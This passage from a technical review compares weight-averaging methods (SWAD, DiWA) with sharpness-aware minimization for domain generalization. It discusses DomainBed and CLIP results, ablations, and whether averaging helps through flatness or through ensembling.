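Cha and colleagues also report a margin of 1.6 points over the best earlier result on each dataset. The longer schedule affects this comparison too, since plain ERM reached 44.0% on DomainNet in the rerun, above the best earlier score of 43.6%. The longer schedule has since become common. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives 15,000 iterations as the DomainBed protocol for DomainNet.

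SWAD's gains vary by domain. On PACS, it scored 82.5% on sketches, against 79.3% for published ERM and 76.6% for the rerun. On photographs it scored 97.3%, against 97.2% and 97.4% for the two baselines. The similar scores on photographs are unsurprising, since the network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. On LabelMe, one of the four photo collections in VLCS, SWAD scored 63.3%, at least a point below both baselines.

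CORAL is an older method that penalizes differences between training domains in the statistics of the network's internal features. It had the best average among the earlier methods, at 64.5%, and adding SWAD raised this to 67.3%. Some of the 2.8-point increase is probably due to training length, because the figure for CORAL alone comes from DomainBed, which used a shorter training schedule on DomainNet. The average increase on the other four datasets was about 2 points. The combination scored 0.4 points higher than SWAD alone.

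### Which parts of SWAD matter

Cha and colleagues removed parts of SWAD one at a time on PACS and VLCS. For these experiments they trained on 60% of the images instead of 80%, to leave room for an in-distribution test set. This is probably why SWAD's PACS score is a point lower here than in the main results.

| Weights averaged | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations 4,000–5,000, every 100th (SWA) | 86.5 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
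| Iterations 4,000–5,000, every one | 86.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| Window from validation loss, every 100th | 86.5 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Start from validation loss, end at 5,000, every one | 87.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Window with the best validation accuracy, every one | 86.2 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| SWAD | 87.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |

With a fixed window, sampling every iteration instead of every 100th raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points. With the window set by the validation loss, it added 0.8. Using the validation loss to set the window added 0.6 points with sparse sampling and 1.3 with dense sampling, and most of that gain came from VLCS. Closing the window early made no difference on PACS but added 1.3 points on VLCS. Some of these differences are within the noise, as the standard errors range from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

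Choosing the window by directly maximizing validation accuracy did worse than SWAD. Cha and colleagues conclude that this choice overfits the validation images.

These results fit the explanation that late weights are overfitted and shouldn't enter the average. Leaving them out could raise accuracy even if the flatness of the minimum were irrelevant.

### ImageNet and its variants

SWAD doesn't use domain labels, so Cha and colleagues also tried it on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 90 epochs and averaged the weights from every iteration of the last 18 epochs, at a constant learning rate. They fixed this window in advance, so the experiment tests dense averaging without using validation loss to choose the window.

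| Test set | ERM | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 36.7 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (lower is better) | 57.6 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| Background challenge, accuracy | 8.7 | 10.9 | 11.8 |

The background challenge tests whether the network still recognizes an object against a different background. SWAD gained 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.1 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so the improvement was larger under shift. But ERM lost about 40 points going from ImageNet to ImageNet-R, and SWAD recovered only two of them. Cha and colleagues give no error bars for these runs.

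### The evidence that SWAD is flatter

Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS by adding random perturbations to the trained weights and recording how much the loss rose. They averaged over 100 perturbations at each radius γ, for radii up to 60. Spread evenly over 23 million weights, a perturbation of length 60 changes each one by about 0.0125. Their formula is

F_γ(w) = E[L(w′) − L(w)], over w′ with ‖w′‖ = ‖w‖ + γ

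The formula as written fixes only the length of w′, so w′ could point in any direction and lie far from w. The text describes a sphere of radius γ around w, which is presumably what the experiments used. On that reading, F_γ is average-case sharpness with perturbations of a fixed length, and is neither adaptive nor logit-normalized. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, so large differences in weight scale seem unlikely, but differences in output scale could still affect the comparison.

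"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" compares the minima found by ERM, SAM, SWAD, and SWA with cyclic and constant learning rates. For each held-out domain, it measures how much the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum, both on the training domains and on the held-out domain. SWAD found the flattest minima in every comparison, and SWA and SAM found flatter minima than ERM on average.

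Cha and colleagues also plotted the loss over a plane through three sets of weights from a single ERM run, taken at iterations 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500. The three points lay near the edge of a flat region of the training loss, while their average lay near the centre of the flat region in both the training and test loss. This is some evidence that training and test surfaces have similar shapes, as the displaced-valley argument assumes. However, the plane shows very little of a space with 23 million dimensions, and the average of three points always lies inside the triangle they form.

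In these plots, the lowest contour on the training surface was below 0.001 in all four cases, while on the test surface it was about 0.10 for photographs, 0.58 for art, 0.73 for sketches and 1.08 for cartoons. Moving to the centre of the valley therefore avoids the steep walls, but most of the loss on the unseen domain remains.

In an appendix, Cha and colleagues note that SWAD ranks first in both flatness and average accuracy, followed by SWA, SAM and ERM. They call this further evidence that seeking flat minima leads to domain generalization.

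SWAD produces networks that are both flatter and more accurate than those of ERM. This is weak evidence for the ranking claim, because the comparison covers only a few methods and the choice of method affects accuracy in several ways at once. SWAD averages weights and also leaves out the late, overfitted ones. Either step could lower sharpness and raise accuracy without the lower sharpness causing the higher accuracy.

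The flatness ranking also uses only PACS, while the accuracy ranking averages five datasets. On VLCS, SWA scored lower than ERM. If SWA is flatter than ERM there too, flatness predicts the wrong order for those two methods, but Cha and colleagues did not measure flatness on VLCS.

Their second argument is based on methods that improve accuracy without seeking flat minima. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another. The table gives the results of both methods on PACS.

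| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 84.8 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SWA (cyclic) | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

CutMix nearly matched SWAD on the training domains but was 3.3 points worse on the unseen domain, so better in-distribution accuracy alone can't explain SWAD's advantage under shift. CutMix's fall below ERM was statistically significant, but Mixup's was not. Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's advantage to flatness, but they did not measure flatness for Mixup or CutMix. If networks trained with CutMix proved as flat as SWAD's, these results would count against their explanation.

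Averaging alone doesn't guarantee a gain either. An exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence, scored 85.5% on the unseen domain, about the same as ERM. With the decay rate that Cha and colleagues used, it covers roughly the last hundred iterations, far fewer than a typical SWAD window.

### SWAD's standing among ResNet-50 methods

Several methods have since outperformed SWAD on DomainBed with the same architecture. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved the ERM baseline by tuning settings that DomainBed leaves fixed, such as training length and the choice of pretrained weights. It also averages the weights from all iterations. Its mean accuracy over the five datasets was 68.9%, against 66.9% for SWAD. Removing the weight averaging lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, more than removing any other component.

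Much of the ERM++ lead over SWAD seems to come from better pretrained weights. Starting from the same older ImageNet weights as SWAD, ERM++ averaged 67.6% in one comparison and 66.6% in another, which is close to SWAD's score. Across four sets of pretrained ResNet-50 weights, the average ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%, a spread more than twice SWAD's gain over the rerun ERM.

Teterwak and colleagues also added SWAD to a version of ERM++ that keeps its validation images separate, because SWAD needs them to set its averaging window. Average accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on DomainNet but fell by 1.3 on TerraIncognita and 1.0 on VLCS. SWAD works better with MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained model. MIRO and SWAD together averaged 68.1%, compared with 65.9% for MIRO alone.

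Ramé and colleagues' DiWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks and reached 68.0%, but it takes much more compute to train. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes DiWA and ensembles as generally the state of the art on these benchmarks, and combines 18 models for each.

Recent papers still use SWAD as a baseline, often with the scores from the 2021 paper. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists it at 88.1% on PACS. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists it at 70.6% on OfficeHome and 50.0% on TerraIncognita, compared with 71.3% and 53.7% for MADG, a 2023 method. Other papers use SWAD in their own training, including *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025), which keeps the default settings.

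*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a test of a sparse approximation to SWAD on OfficeHome, using 180 runs across five algorithms. The approximation was necessary because the runs had saved weights only every 100 steps. Averaging gave higher accuracy on the unseen domain and more reliable confidence scores than two rules that pick a single checkpoint. The procedure also recomputed the stored statistics of the network's normalization layers, so the gain can't be attributed to averaging alone.

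### Larger pretrained models

Most of the strongest recent results start from CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing each image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". On DomainNet, *Dual-Path Stable Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 46.42% accuracy for CLIP used this way with a ResNet-50, against 46.55% for SWAD. With ViT-B/16, a larger transformer network, CLIP reaches 56.59%.

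Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, retrained SWAD and other methods from an open version of CLIP with ViT-B/16. The table shows some of the methods' average accuracies on the five DomainBed datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5 |
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 |
| SWAD | 72.2 |
| Averaging all weights after an initial period | 73.6 |
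| MIRO | 75.0 |
| MIRO + SWAD | 77.0 |
| MIRO + averaging all weights after an initial period | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 |

SWAD beat ERM by 6.7 points here, a larger margin than with the ResNet-50. But ERM was a poor baseline, since training CLIP with it on the source domains gave worse results than CLIP with no further training. SWAD did worse than the original CLIP on four of the five datasets. Its higher average came from TerraIncognita, where it scored 49.0% and the original CLIP scored 33.2%.

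A simpler averaging method that doesn't use validation loss to choose a window beat SWAD by 1.4 points. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because SWAD chooses its window using images from the training domains. The window had been the most useful part of SWAD on ResNet-50, so its value appears to depend on the model and training setup.

CLIPood, the best single method in the table, averages the fine-tuned weights with the original CLIP weights and uses the text encoder to regularize the outputs. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) takes this approach further and reports an average of 79.0% with ViT-B/16, although different CLIP weights may account for part of the gap to CLIPood. All the recent competitors named in *SHED* (2026), including CLIPood, are built on CLIP. SWAD still appears as a baseline in some CLIP papers, including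 *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025).

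## Whether weight averaging works through flatness or through combining models

Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's accuracy to its flatter minima. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does nothing about the shift term in the SWAD bound. They argue instead that averaging the weights of several networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions, which helps because different networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar data and some of those mistakes cancel. On this account, averaging may also flatten the minimum, but the flatness isn't what raises accuracy.

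### Averaged weights as an approximate ensemble

An ensemble runs several trained networks on the same input and averages their outputs. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members, but running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one. Weight averaging merges the members into a single network, so only one has to run.

Write f(x, w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and w̄ for the mean of M sets of weights w_1 to w_M. Ramé and colleagues show that

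f(x, w̄) = (1/M) Σ_m f(x, w_m) + O(Δ²)

where Δ is the largest distance from any member to the mean. The proof expands each member's output around w̄. To first order, a member's output differs from f(x, w̄) by an amount proportional to w_m − w̄, and these differences add up to zero because w̄ is the mean. Only terms of order Δ² remain. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), a paper on domain generalization, gives the same approximation and classes weight averaging as a variant of ensemble learning.

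The two-weight network with output u·v·x shows when averaging weights stops approximating an ensemble. At x = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8) give outputs of 1 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.98. The averaged weights (1.1, 0.9) give 0.99, which is close to that mean. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output 1, so an ensemble of the two also outputs 1, but the averaged weights (5.5, 0.55) output 3.025. For the approximation to hold, the members have to be near each other in weight space, even if they compute the same function.

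### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

A training run depends on the sample of training data, the order of the batches, the hyperparameters and other accidents. Let f̄(x) be the mean prediction on x over all such runs. For squared error on a target domain T, Ramé and colleagues decompose the expected error of the averaged network as

E[L_T(w̄)] = E[bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov] + O(Δ̄²)

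where the expectation on the right is over target examples (x, y), and

bias = y − f̄(x)

var = E[(f(x, w) − f̄(x))²]

cov = E[(f(x, w) − f̄(x))·(f(x, w′) − f̄(x))], for two members w and w′

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible runs. Variance is the spread of single runs around that mean, and covariance is the extent to which two runs deviate from it together. The last term, locality, is the expected value of Δ² and reflects the error in treating averaged weights as an ensemble.

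The table gives the expected error for members that make mostly the same mistakes (a covariance of 0.18) and for members that make mostly different ones (0.04). Both cases use a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.20, and leave out locality.

| Members | Covariance 0.18 | Covariance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.172 |
| 20 | 0.281 | 0.148 |
| 60 | 0.280 | 0.143 |

Averaging does not change the bias. Adding members lowers the error towards bias² + cov, which is 0.28 in one case and 0.14 in the other. The improvement over a single member is ((M − 1)/M)·(var − cov), so five members achieve 80% of the maximum improvement.

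Ramé and colleagues tested the role of covariance on OfficeHome, training on three domains and testing on art. They measured the diversity of two models as the number of images only one model got wrong, divided by the number both got wrong. Averaging improved accuracy over the individual members more when the members were more diverse, and networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. They then averaged the best M of 60 checkpoints from a single run, and the best M of 60 networks from separate runs. The two averages were equally accurate for small M, but the average of separate runs became more accurate than the other as M increased.

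### Why the kind of shift matters

If the average model fits the source domain almost perfectly, its squared bias on the target has two main parts:

E[bias²] ≈ ∫ (f_T(x) − f_S(x))² p_T(x) dx, over inputs found in both domains
 + ∫ (f_T(x) − f̄(x))² p_T(x) dx, over inputs found only in the target

Here f_S and f_T are the correct labels in the source and target, and p_T is the target distribution. The first integral is correlation shift. The networks have all learned the source labels, so they make the same errors.

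Variance, by contrast, grows as target inputs move away from the training inputs. To derive this, Ramé and colleagues assume the kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves like a method that compares inputs using a fixed similarity function K. If no two training inputs resemble each other and each has K(x_s, x_s) = λ, the variance on an input x is

var(x) = K(x, x) − Σ_s K(x, x_s)²/λ

With K(x, x) = λ = 1, an input with similarity 0.9 to one training example and 0 to the rest has a variance of 0.19, but if the similarity is only 0.1, the variance is 0.99. In the second case, the training data barely constrain the network's answer, so different runs give different answers. Averaging should therefore help under diversity shift and fail under correlation shift.

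The terms don't match the shifts exactly. The second integral in the bias also comes from diversity shift, because it covers inputs that never occur in training. If the models from every run misclassify pencil sketches in the same way, averaging them will not correct the mistake. Ramé and colleagues call this part of the bias support mismatch and suggest that good pretraining can reduce it.

They tested the prediction about correlation shift on Colored MNIST, using DomainBed's small convolutional network for digits. Each column in the table gives accuracy on one held-out domain, labelled by how colour relates to the digit's class there. All methods used training-domain validation.

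| Method | 90% link | 80% link | Link reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 |
| Averaging along one run | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| Weights of 20 runs averaged | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 |

Neither kind of weight averaging beat ERM on average, and neither helped when the link was reversed. Choosing models by test-domain accuracy raised ERM's accuracy to 21.5% on the reversed domain, but the two averaging methods stayed at 10.2% and 10.6%. Under the same selection rule, IRM and Fishr, which are designed to find features with a stable relation to the label, reached 58.5% and 58.9%.

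This result fits the decomposition but does little to distinguish it from the flatness account. The SWAD theorem assumes that the same rule labels every domain, so it doesn't guarantee a gain on Colored MNIST either. Locality may also explain some of the loss. The ensemble, which doesn't need nearby weights, fell only 0.4 points below ERM on average, compared with 1.4 for averaging weights along one run.

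### DiWA

Checkpoints from one run share their hyperparameters, data order and augmentation, so their covariance is high. Ramé and colleagues designed diverse weight averaging (DiWA) to lower it by combining separate runs:

1. Start every run from the same pretrained weights and the same initial classifier, which is the network's last layer.
2. Train M networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, batch orders and augmentations.
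3. From each run, keep the weights with the best validation accuracy.
4. Average all M sets of weights. Alternatively, go through them in order of validation accuracy and include each one only if the average does not get worse on the validation images.

The training cost is lower than it may seem, because DiWA averages the runs that DomainBed's hyperparameter search would otherwise discard.

Both the shared starting point and moderate hyperparameters are necessary. The table shows accuracy on OfficeHome's art domain when 20 runs violate one condition at a time. A single ERM run, chosen from a search over the moderate range, scored 62.9%.

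| Setting | Averaged weights | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial classifier, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial classifiers | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different initial classifiers improved the ensemble but hurt the averaged network. Diversity among the networks helps weight averaging only if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

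Within these limits, more diversity helped. Averaging 60 networks, some trained with ERM, some with a form of Mixup and some with CORAL, gave 69.1% on art, compared with 67.7% for averaging 60 ERM networks.

The next table gives the results on the five DomainBed datasets with a ResNet-50. In these runs, the classifier was first trained alone on frozen pretrained features (linear probing). The 60-member version pools runs from three splits of the data.

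| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Averaging along one run | 87.8 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 88.1 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, 20 members | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 members | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

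DiWA with 60 members beat ERM by 2.4 points, but averaging weights along a single run gained 1.5 of those points. Much of DiWA's 1.1-point lead over SWAD's published average also came from linear probing. With a randomly initialized classifier, DiWA averaged 67.1%, 0.2 points more than SWAD. With linear probing, DiWA reached 67.1% with five members, which was three quarters of the gain from 20 members. The decomposition predicts 84% of that gain, which is reasonably close given that it describes squared error rather than accuracy.

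The averaged network also provides better features for retraining. Ramé and colleagues retrained only the last layer on 20% of the labelled images from the art domain, which raised accuracy to 68.0% for ERM and 70.4% for DiWA. *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2025) also covers both unseen domains and the setting with a few labelled target examples.

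### Combining averaging with SAM

SAM targets flatness more directly than averaging does. If flatness explained the success of averaging, SAM should do at least as well, and combining the two should do even better. Ramé and colleagues argue that neither prediction holds under distribution shift.

On OfficeHome with art held out, SAM's minima were at least comparable in flatness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, to those from averaging weights along one training run. This held on both the training domains and the unseen one. SAM's accuracy on art was 63.5%, against 65.0% for averaging and 62.9% for ERM. Combining SAM with averaging gave flatter minima than either alone, but lower accuracy than averaging alone.

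Using SAM in each DiWA run also reduced accuracy on art. It fell from 66.7% to 65.4% with selected members, from 67.3% to 66.7% with all 20, and from 67.7% to 67.4% with 60. On the full benchmark, Cha and colleagues had already found that SWAD worked less well on top of SAM than on top of ERM:

| Dataset | ERM | SAM | SWAD | SAM + SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
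| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 65.5 |

Two thirds of the 1.4-point gap between SWAD and SAM + SWAD comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM did worse than ERM even without averaging. On the other four datasets the gap averages about 0.6 points. Cha and colleagues ran the combination with SAM's default settings, although they tuned SAM when they used it alone. The evidence that the two methods conflict is therefore modest, but no dataset shows the gain that the flatness account predicts.

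In-distribution results look different. Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared SWA, SAM and averaged SAM on 42 image, language and graph tasks in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* They left out domain generalization because Cha and colleagues had covered it. For a WideResNet, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-100 (tiny images in 100 classes), SWA raised the baseline accuracy of 80.93% by 1.62 points, SAM by 1.82 and averaged SAM by 2.24.

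Kaddour and colleagues report that averaged SAM did better than the worse of the two methods in 39 of the 42 tasks, which is a weak test. By the mean scores in their tables, the combination beat the better method in about half the tasks. The contrast between in-distribution success and OOD failure also comes from separate studies with different networks and tuning, so distribution shift may not be its only cause.

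Ramé and colleagues prefer the explanation that SAM makes the averaged models more alike. Checkpoints along a SAM run were much less diverse than checkpoints along an ERM run, so var − cov was presumably smaller and averaging helped less. Cha and colleagues had conjectured the same about their own result. Their conjecture treats the averaged weights as an ensemble, which is a notable concession because their paper introduced the flatness account.

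### Which method finds flatter minima

The argument from SAM depends on SAM being as flat as averaging, and the studies disagree about this. In their measurements on PACS, Cha and colleagues found SWA flatter than SAM. Kaddour and colleagues used the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, taking its median over training batches, and found the opposite on two tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
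|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet on CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network on Code2 (summarizing Python code) | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

The choice of measure may explain much of this. The largest eigenvalue reflects worst-case sharpness, which is close to what SAM minimizes, while Cha and colleagues measured average-case sharpness at larger radii. These two measures can rank the same networks in opposite order.

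Curvature at a single point can also miss a steep wall nearby. Kaddour and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines from the SAM and SWA solutions to the one from ordinary training. A step from SAM's solution towards the ordinary one gave about twice the loss of an equal step the other way, whereas for SWA the two losses were about the same. SAM's solution was in a different valley from the ordinary one, but near its edge. Averaging SAM's checkpoints moved the solution away from the edge. This supports the geometric explanation for averaging, at least in-distribution.

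The disagreement can't be due entirely to the choice of sharpness measure, because the Hessian trace used by Ramé and colleagues should agree with average-case sharpness at small radii. Their results came from OfficeHome, not PACS, and SAM's radius may have differed, so the rest of the disagreement could be due to the data, the tuning or the size of the perturbations. If SWA is flatter than SAM on a given benchmark, its higher accuracy there is not evidence against the flatness account.

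The Code2 results are harder to explain by flatness. The largest eigenvalue was slightly higher with SWA than with ordinary training, yet SWA raised the graph network's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, by 0.83 points. SAM cut the eigenvalue by about a third and raised F1 by 0.57 points. By this measure, averaging improved the network without flattening it, but this is only one task, and it is not a domain-generalization task.

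### How far the two accounts compete

The decomposition holds for squared error, but the benchmark networks train with cross-entropy and the tables report accuracy. Ramé and colleagues expect it to extend to other losses. It also requires the networks' weights to be close together, a condition that DiWA relaxes to linear mode connectivity. DiWA's comparisons on OfficeHome and PACS suggest that weight averaging still approximates ensembling under this looser condition, since averaged weights performed about as well as ensembles of the same networks.

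The averaged weights did slightly but consistently better than the ensembles in those comparisons, though there is no obvious reason for an approximation to an ensemble to outperform it. The difference must come from the second-order terms that the proof discards. Ramé and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work but point to an earlier explanation that involves the Hessian on OOD data, so curvature may play some part in their results.

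The formula for variance is less well supported. It treats the training data and the starting weights as fixed. But in the kernel regime, a network trained to convergence with squared error from fixed weights on fixed data ends at essentially the same function whatever the order of its batches. The formula therefore seems to describe the spread between DiWA's runs poorly. The idea that networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs does not depend on the formula.

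A short calculation, found in neither paper, shows how closely the two accounts can overlap. Suppose the loss is squared error and the members are close enough for their outputs to be linear in the weights. Let δ_m = w_m − w̄, and let H_T be the Hessian of the target loss. The first-order terms cancel as before, so

(1/M) Σ_m L_T(w_m) − L_T(w̄) = (1/M) Σ_m ½ δ_mᵀ H_T δ_m

The left side is how much averaging improves on the typical member. The right side is the curvature of the target loss in the directions where the members differ, and it equals the variance of the members' predictions around their own mean. For example, suppose a model predicts w·x and the target is a single example with x = 1 and y = 1. The members w = 0.8 and w = 1.4 have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.10. Averaging their weights gives w = 1.1, which has a squared error of 0.01. The gain of 0.09 equals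 the variance of the two predictions, and also half the curvature (2) times each member's squared distance from the mean (0.3²).

The gain therefore comes from cancelling the members' disagreements, and it also depends on curvature, but in the opposite direction from the flatness account. Averaging helps more when the target loss is steeper in the directions where the members differ. The curvature in the example is the same for every w, so the averaged model is lower in the valley but no flatter than its members.

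Real loss surfaces aren't quadratic, and averaging often does lower their measured curvature, so flatness and combining models could both contribute. DiWA's experiments don't separate the two. Ramé and colleagues measured the flatness of ERM, averaging along one run, SAM, and SAM combined with averaging along one run, but not of DiWA. DiWA's networks may be flatter as well as more diverse. A cleaner test would compare equally flat averaged networks whose members differ in diversity.

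Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SeWA*, learn which checkpoints to average and find that a few are enough, whereas SWAD uses every iteration. They also derive generalization bounds from stability, meaning how little a trained model changes when one training example does, that are tighter than those for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. These bounds apply to new data from the training distribution, so they don't explain gains on an unseen domain.

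*Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift* (2023) reports that SWAD and a simple moving average both improve the performance on unseen domains of small networks trained to imitate larger ones. A simplified averaging method that needs no validation during training also worked. The paper leaves the reasons for these gains, and their connection to flat minima, for future work.

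## Training that reduces sharpness directly, tested on shifted data

Weight averaging lowers sharpness only as a side effect. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes low sharpness part of the training objective. SAM looks for weights that minimize the highest loss within a radius ρ:

min over w of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ)]

The bracket equals the training loss plus worst-case sharpness. If lower sharpness improves accuracy under distribution shift, SAM should beat ERM on DomainBed.

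### SAM's two-step update

Finding the true maximum at every training step would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it. It treats the loss as a straight slope near w, which puts the worst perturbation along the gradient:

δ* = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

SAM then takes the gradient at w + δ*, ignoring the fact that δ* itself depends on w. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of examples and move the weights uphill by a distance ρ.
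2. Compute the gradient again at this higher point.
3. Return to the original weights and take the descent step using the second gradient.

Suppose a network with output u·v·x and loss ½(uv − 1)² starts at u = 2, v = 0.6, and is trained by sharpness-aware minimization with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Since uv = 1.2, the gradient is 0.2 · (0.6, 2) = (0.12, 0.40), which has length 0.418. Rescaling it to length ρ gives an uphill move of (0.029, 0.096), which leads to (2.029, 0.696). The gradient there is (0.286, 0.835). Subtracting a tenth of this second gradient from the original weights gives (1.971, 0.517), whereas an ordinary gradient step would give (1.988, 0.560).

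The minima of this network form the curve uv = 1, and the largest curvature on it is u² + v², which is lowest at (1, 1). The difference u² − v² measures how far the weights are from that balanced point. It starts at 3.64, and the ordinary step leaves it unchanged after rounding, while the SAM step lowers it to 3.62. Repeated SAM steps move the weights towards the flattest minimum, but all the minima on the curve compute the same function, so this flattening doesn't change the fitted network's predictions.

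SAM's second gradient is about twice as long as the ordinary one in this example, so SAM takes a larger step at the same learning rate. It needs two gradients per iteration, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### SAM on DomainBed

Cha and colleagues ran SAM on DomainBed to compare it with SWAD. The table shows SAM's accuracy alongside that of the published ERM baseline and their rerun of ERM, which trained longer on DomainNet.

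| Dataset | SAM | Gain over published ERM | Gain over rerun ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.8 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| VLCS | 79.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| OfficeHome | 69.6 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 43.3 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Average | 64.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |

SAM was presumably trained on the longer DomainNet schedule too, which would make the rerun the fairer baseline. SAM beats the rerun by only 0.3 points on average. It is clearly better on OfficeHome and VLCS and clearly worse on TerraIncognita. Its gain on PACS over the published baseline is not significant.

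SAM's worse performance than ERM on TerraIncognita doesn't seem to be due to poor tuning. In *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on that dataset with SAM at a range of radii, and SAM did worse than ERM at every radius.

### Eight variants on four smaller benchmarks

Schapiro and Zhao report larger gains than these. They compared SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimizer, training on one source domain and testing on one target domain. In two of the four datasets, the target consists of altered MNIST handwritten digits. The target digits are rotated by 60 degrees in Rotated MNIST, and every target pixel value is increased by 1 in Color Shifted MNIST. Unlike Colored MNIST, Color Shifted MNIST does not link colour to labels.

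The other two datasets contain natural shifts. In Covertype, the task is to predict the type of forest at a location. The source is the 50,000 locations nearest to water and the target is the 50,000 farthest away. In Portraits, the task is to predict the gender of American high school seniors from photographs taken between 1905 and 2013. The source is the oldest 2,000 photographs and the target is the newest 2,000. The shifts in all four datasets are closer to diversity shift than to correlation shift.

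Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beat Adam by 4.76% on average and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. These are relative gains, equal to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points.

| Dataset | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 25.3 | 26.1 | 27.2 (FisherSAM) |
| Color Shifted MNIST | 85.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 (FisherSAM) |
| Covertype | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 (FriendlySAM) |
| Portraits | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 (FriendlySAM) |

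About two thirds of SAM's average gain comes from Color Shifted MNIST, where Adam's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three random seeds. On the other three datasets, SAM gained 1.6 points on average. The figure for the strongest variants also uses whichever variant did best on each dataset, so no single variant achieved it.

Schapiro and Zhao tuned the Adam baseline less than its competitors. They list one setting for Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001, but they tried several settings for SAM and each variant and reported the best accuracy on each dataset. They appear to have chosen these settings by target accuracy, which DomainBed calls the oracle rule. SAM also used Adam for its descent steps with a learning rate ten times higher, so some of SAM's advantage could come from the learning rate.

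The next table gives the number of settings that their lists of values imply, assuming they tried every combination, and the average accuracy over the four datasets.

| Method | How it differs from SAM | Settings | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | no uphill step | 1 | 66.6 |
| K-SAM | uses only the half of each batch with the highest loss | 5 | 69.8 |
| ASAM | scales the perturbation to each weight's size | 5 | 69.9 |
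| SAM | | 5 | 70.0 |
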